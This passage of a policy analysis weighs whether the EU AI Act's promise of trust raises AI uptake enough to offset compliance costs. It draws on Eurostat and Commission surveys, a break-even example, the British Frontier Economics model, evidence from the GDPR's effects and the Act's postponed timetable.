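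Laux and colleagues mainly object that the Commission treated trustworthiness as a matter of acceptable risk. Under the proposal, a high-risk system could go on the market if its remaining risks were judged acceptable, usually by its developer. They argue that no one can settle whether a system is trustworthy before it goes on sale, because trustworthiness depends on continuing checks and accountability. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) adds that such judgements will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people making them have legitimacy.

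They also question the order of cause and effect. Research on other technologies shows that people who trust the authorities tend to find the risks more acceptable. Trust in the authorities may lead people to accept a technology, in which case the AI Act can succeed only if people trust the Act itself. Or people who already like a technology may be more willing to trust its regulators, in which case the law has less influence than people's experience of AI. Pew's finding that people who are excited about AI trust regulators more fits both explanations.

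Defenders of the Act can reply that legislators aimed first to make AI trustworthy. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that Article 1 of the final Act promotes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" but that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. On this reading, the law should make AI safer, and any trust that follows is deserved. Likewise, in Akerlof's argument, buyers return to the market because the goods have improved.

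This is a good defence of the law, but it weakens the economic claim. If AI becomes safer and nobody notices, there is no trust premium. If people notice and judge AI more accurately, some will use it less. Irlenbusch, in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people sometimes underuse AI that would help them but also rely too much on deficient systems. More accurate judgements would increase demand for the helpful systems and reduce it for the deficient ones.

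## Whether trust raises uptake enough to offset the cost

Even if the AI Act makes people trust AI more, the Commission's argument holds only if companies respond by buying more of it. The Commission had some evidence on this before it proposed the law. *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues, 2020) reports telephone interviews with 9,640 firms in 30 European countries, carried out for the Commission in early 2020. Of these firms, 65% called citizens' lack of trust an obstacle to adopting AI, but only 26–28% called it a major one.

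About as many firms named regulation as a major external obstacle (29%) as named a lack of trust among citizens, and more named liability for damage (33%). The most common internal obstacles were difficulty hiring people with the right skills (57%) and the cost of adopting AI (52%). A law that reassures citizens might therefore remove one obstacle and worsen another that is about as common.

### What firms say now

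Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why they don't. In 2025 these firms made up 11.1% of EU firms with at least ten employees. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, gives their answers for two years.

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
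| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

High costs were a reason for 38.4% in 2025, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026).

*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) covers eight reasons in Eurostat's data, and none of them concerns customers' trust. That absence is not evidence that customers' mistrust doesn't matter. The closest reason is ethical considerations, which 3.45% of firms with 50 to 249 employees cited, compared with 10.51% for lack of expertise. These shares look low because they are percentages of all firms of that size, including those that already use AI.

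About 30% of firms of that size used AI in 2025. If every firm that cited ethics as a reason for not using AI had adopted it, the share would have been about 34%, an increase of roughly a ninth. If the 7.51% of firms that cited unclear legal consequences had adopted it instead, the increase would have been about a quarter. Firms can give several reasons, so removing one would persuade only some of those that cited it, though it might also lead existing users to buy more.

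On these figures, legal certainty could raise uptake more than trust could. But the share of firms citing legal uncertainty did not fall between 2024 and 2025, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. One likely reason is that firms were still waiting for the technical standards that will set out how to comply.

A newer survey shows mistrust in a high-risk use. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Commission survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms, published in October. Cost (50%), legal uncertainty (49%) and lack of expertise (48%) were again common barriers, and 49% of firms did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. The Act treats many such systems as high-risk, so it may raise uptake here by easing that mistrust. However, these doubts are the employers' own, not their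 customers', and proof that the software works might reassure an employer more than regulation would.

### Uptake has grown without much trust

According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, the share of EU firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023 and 20.0% in 2025. The share hardly changed in the two years after the Commission's proposal, then more than doubled as generative AI spread. Part of the later increase arose because Eurostat counted eight AI technologies in 2025 instead of seven.

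| Size of firm | Used AI in 2021 | Used AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 employees | 6% | 17% |
| 50–249 employees | 13% | 30% |
| 250 or more employees | 28% | 55% |

The 2021 figures come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). The gap in AI use between large and small firms has widened. This does not necessarily contradict the Commission's claim that small firms would gain most from trust, because that claim was mainly about small firms that sell AI, and these figures count firms that use it.

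Workers use AI more than these company figures suggest. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at least weekly.

The survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG showed that many people also use AI without trusting it. They may find it useful enough to put up with its mistakes, they may check what it produces, or their employer may expect them to use it. In high-risk uses, the person affected often has no choice. A job applicant who distrusts recruitment software can hardly avoid it if every large employer uses it, so the supplier may not lose a sale because of her distrust.

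Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. Among those who hadn't, 64% said the main reason was that they didn't need it, and 7% said it was concern about privacy and security. If everyone in that 7% had used it, the share of users would have risen only to about 37%.

Trust may matter more for how much people use AI than for whether they start using it. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* describes a Commission survey from early 2026 in which 39% named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using AI more, and 36% named accuracy.

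### A break-even example

None of these surveys shows how much extra demand would offset the cost. A hypothetical supplier that sells €170,000 of AI a year and keeps 20% of each additional sale as profit would need extra sales worth five times its compliance cost to break even.

If compliance costs €6,500, in the middle of the Commission's range, the supplier needs €32,500 in extra sales, an increase of about 19%. If it costs €29,277, the CEPS figure before any discount, the supplier needs €146,385, or about 86% more. The result changes a great deal with the supplier's size and margin:

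| Yearly sales | Profit on extra sales | Growth needed to recover €6,500 | Growth needed to recover €29,277 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €170,000 | 20% | 19% | 86% |
| €170,000 | 60% | 6% | 29% |
| €1 million | 20% | 3% | 15% |

A margin of 60% is plausible for software that costs little to copy, and a supplier that sells one system to many customers can spread compliance costs over all of them. Customers might also pay more for a system they trust instead of buying more of it. The first supplier could recover its costs by raising prices 4% or 17%, if it lost no customers. None of these figures includes the cost of building a quality management system.

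Recovering the cost is much harder than keeping uptake from falling. If the first supplier's sales stay at €170,000, the official statistics will show no harm from the law, but its profit will drop from €34,000 to €27,500, or to about €4,700 in the expensive case. Even sales growth of 19% would count towards recovering the cost only if trust caused it. A supplier that sells more because its models have improved would have made those sales without the law.

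The Commission could be right about the market as a whole while the firms that have to comply still lose money, because other suppliers may share the extra sales. Suppose only one of ten such suppliers sells a high-risk system and has to spend €6,500 on compliance. If greater trust in AI raises everyone's sales by 1.9%, the ten together earn about €6,500 more, which covers the cost. But each supplier earns only €650 of that, so the one that paid for compliance is €5,850 worse off, while the other nine gain without paying anything.

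### The British model

Unlike the Commission's impact assessment, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (Frontier Economics, 2023) put the trust effect into an economic model. The study, which the British government commissioned, compared two hypothetical systems with a future without new AI rules. A central AI regulator would be in charge of one system, while in the other the government would adapt the existing rules for each sector.

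Frontier modelled four effects on AI businesses. Bans remove some products from the market, and compliance costs change what firms do. Trust affects how much AI customers buy and how willing they are to share data, and regulation can change how uncertain investors are about the market. Shared data can improve the products, which attracts more customers, who then share more data.

Bans had by far the largest effect on the value of the AI market. Frontier also found that higher trust "could significantly mitigate" the costs of regulation. That supports the direction of the Commission's argument, but it is weaker than saying trust would offset the whole cost.

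The finding also assumes that a law would raise trust. Frontier Economics' model can estimate what a rise in trust would be worth, but it can't establish that a law would produce one. Frontier took its evidence from published research and discussions with stakeholders, and in 2023 no country had a general AI law whose effect on trust anyone could have measured. Frontier called the result indicative and recommended more research. It could not put a value on preventing harm, which it regarded as a key benefit of regulation.

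The study also notes that regulation could be a substantial extra cost for companies that develop AI for their own use. They don't sell the AI, so they cannot recover that cost through extra sales of it. Any benefit from trust would have to come through their other products, or through staff and customers who are more willing to accept the system.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest precedent. Its preamble also links trust to the growth of the digital economy, and it has applied since May 2018, so researchers have had years to study its effects.

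*Did the GDPR Increase Trust in Data Collectors?* (Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) reports a panel survey conducted in Germany around the date the law took effect, and an experiment in which some respondents received information about the law. Neither produced evidence that the GDPR had increased trust. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a large EU digital law reassures people, and it counts against the Commission's claim, although it covers only one country and a short period.

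The GDPR also let people refuse data collection, and some did. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used data from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites to compare places where the law applied with places where it didn't. The company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR, though it could follow the remaining ones for longer. If people share less data when they have more control over it, the data-sharing effect in Frontier's model could have the opposite sign.

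The effects on supply were larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The model does not count the value of better privacy, and some of the apps that left may have abused people's data. Still, if trust had raised demand enough to cover the costs, one would expect more developers to have entered the market.

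Investment fell as well. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to American start-ups, EU start-ups had 17.6% fewer deals and raised 39.6% less in an average deal. These were early results, and the comparison also captures anything else that helped American start-ups at the time.

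The percentages should not be applied to the AI Act. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, while the Act's main requirements cover a small part of the AI market. Many apps are free and earn very little, so even a small cost can make them not worth keeping, whereas a supplier of medical AI may be able to pass its costs on to hospitals. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before sale, which the GDPR does not, and this could give buyers more reason to trust the product. The risk to products that earn little still applies, as does the warning that a law meant to create trust may not create any that researchers can detect.

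### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act cannot yet provide evidence of its own, because its main requirements do not apply. The EU has postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from a Spanish law firm, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
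|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' enforcement powers, and duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers' duty to mark AI-generated content, and bans on AI that makes sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent |
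| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new bans and the delay for high-risk systems. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the new date for marking AI-generated content. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish their work, and that enforcement in practice also depends on each country setting up its authorities.

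The Omnibus also narrowed the Act. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Commission can also limit how far the Act applies where other sector laws already contain similar requirements.

When it proposed the changes in November 2025, the Commission expected the whole package, which also covered data and cybersecurity rules, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It attributed at least €225 million a year of this to lighter AI Act duties for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documentation. In 2021, it had expected all firms together to spend €100 million to €500 million on compliance in 2025, so the annual savings for smaller companies alone are more than twice the low end of that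 estimate. Either the Act costs more than the Commission expected in 2021, or its new estimate of savings is too high.

### Two ways to read the delay

In 2021 the European Commission wrote that firm requirements would give citizens "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions". It has not abandoned the idea that the law makes AI more trustworthy, which Eurostat, part of the Commission, repeated in April 2026. But the Commission's plan to increase the use of AI, the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, emphasises other barriers. SMEunited's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a statement from an association of small businesses, lists the main barriers the strategy identified for small firms as a lack of skills, limited finance and too few tools designed for them, and does not include mistrust.

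Critics can take the delay as an admission that trust does not reliably repay the cost of compliance. If it did, postponing the rules would deprive firms of a benefit, and industry would not be asking for more time. *Shaping Europe's Competitiveness with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Employers' Group of the EESC, an EU advisory body, calls for lower compliance costs to close the gap in uptake between large and small firms. Its own statistics only partly support this, since the most common barrier in them is lack of expertise, and a firm that is unsure what the law means may want clearer rules more than fewer rules.

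Defenders can reply that delaying the rules was the better choice, because without finished standards they would have produced neither trust nor legal certainty. They can add that uptake more than doubled while the EU was adopting the Act, and that public support for regulation remains strong. In the survey that HTN describes, 80% of people favoured careful regulation of AI, and the share who thought the EU protected their digital rights well rose from 44% to 51% in a year. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act still apply.

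The growth in AI uptake doesn't show whether trust raises uptake enough to offset the cost. The official figures combine every kind of AI, from spam filters to medical software, and most of it will never be high-risk. No provider has yet had to put a recruitment or loan system through the Act's conformity assessment, so customers have had no such assurance to respond to. Some firms may have prepared early and others may have held back, but the effects of these reactions can't be distinguished in the overall figures from the effect of much better AI.

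A proper test would compare sales of high-risk systems before and after December 2027 with sales of similar systems that the requirements do not cover. AI built into regulated products could be one comparison until August 2028. Researchers would also need to measure customers' trust and suppliers' costs, because higher sales alone would not show that trust had caused the increase or that the extra revenue had covered the cost of compliance.
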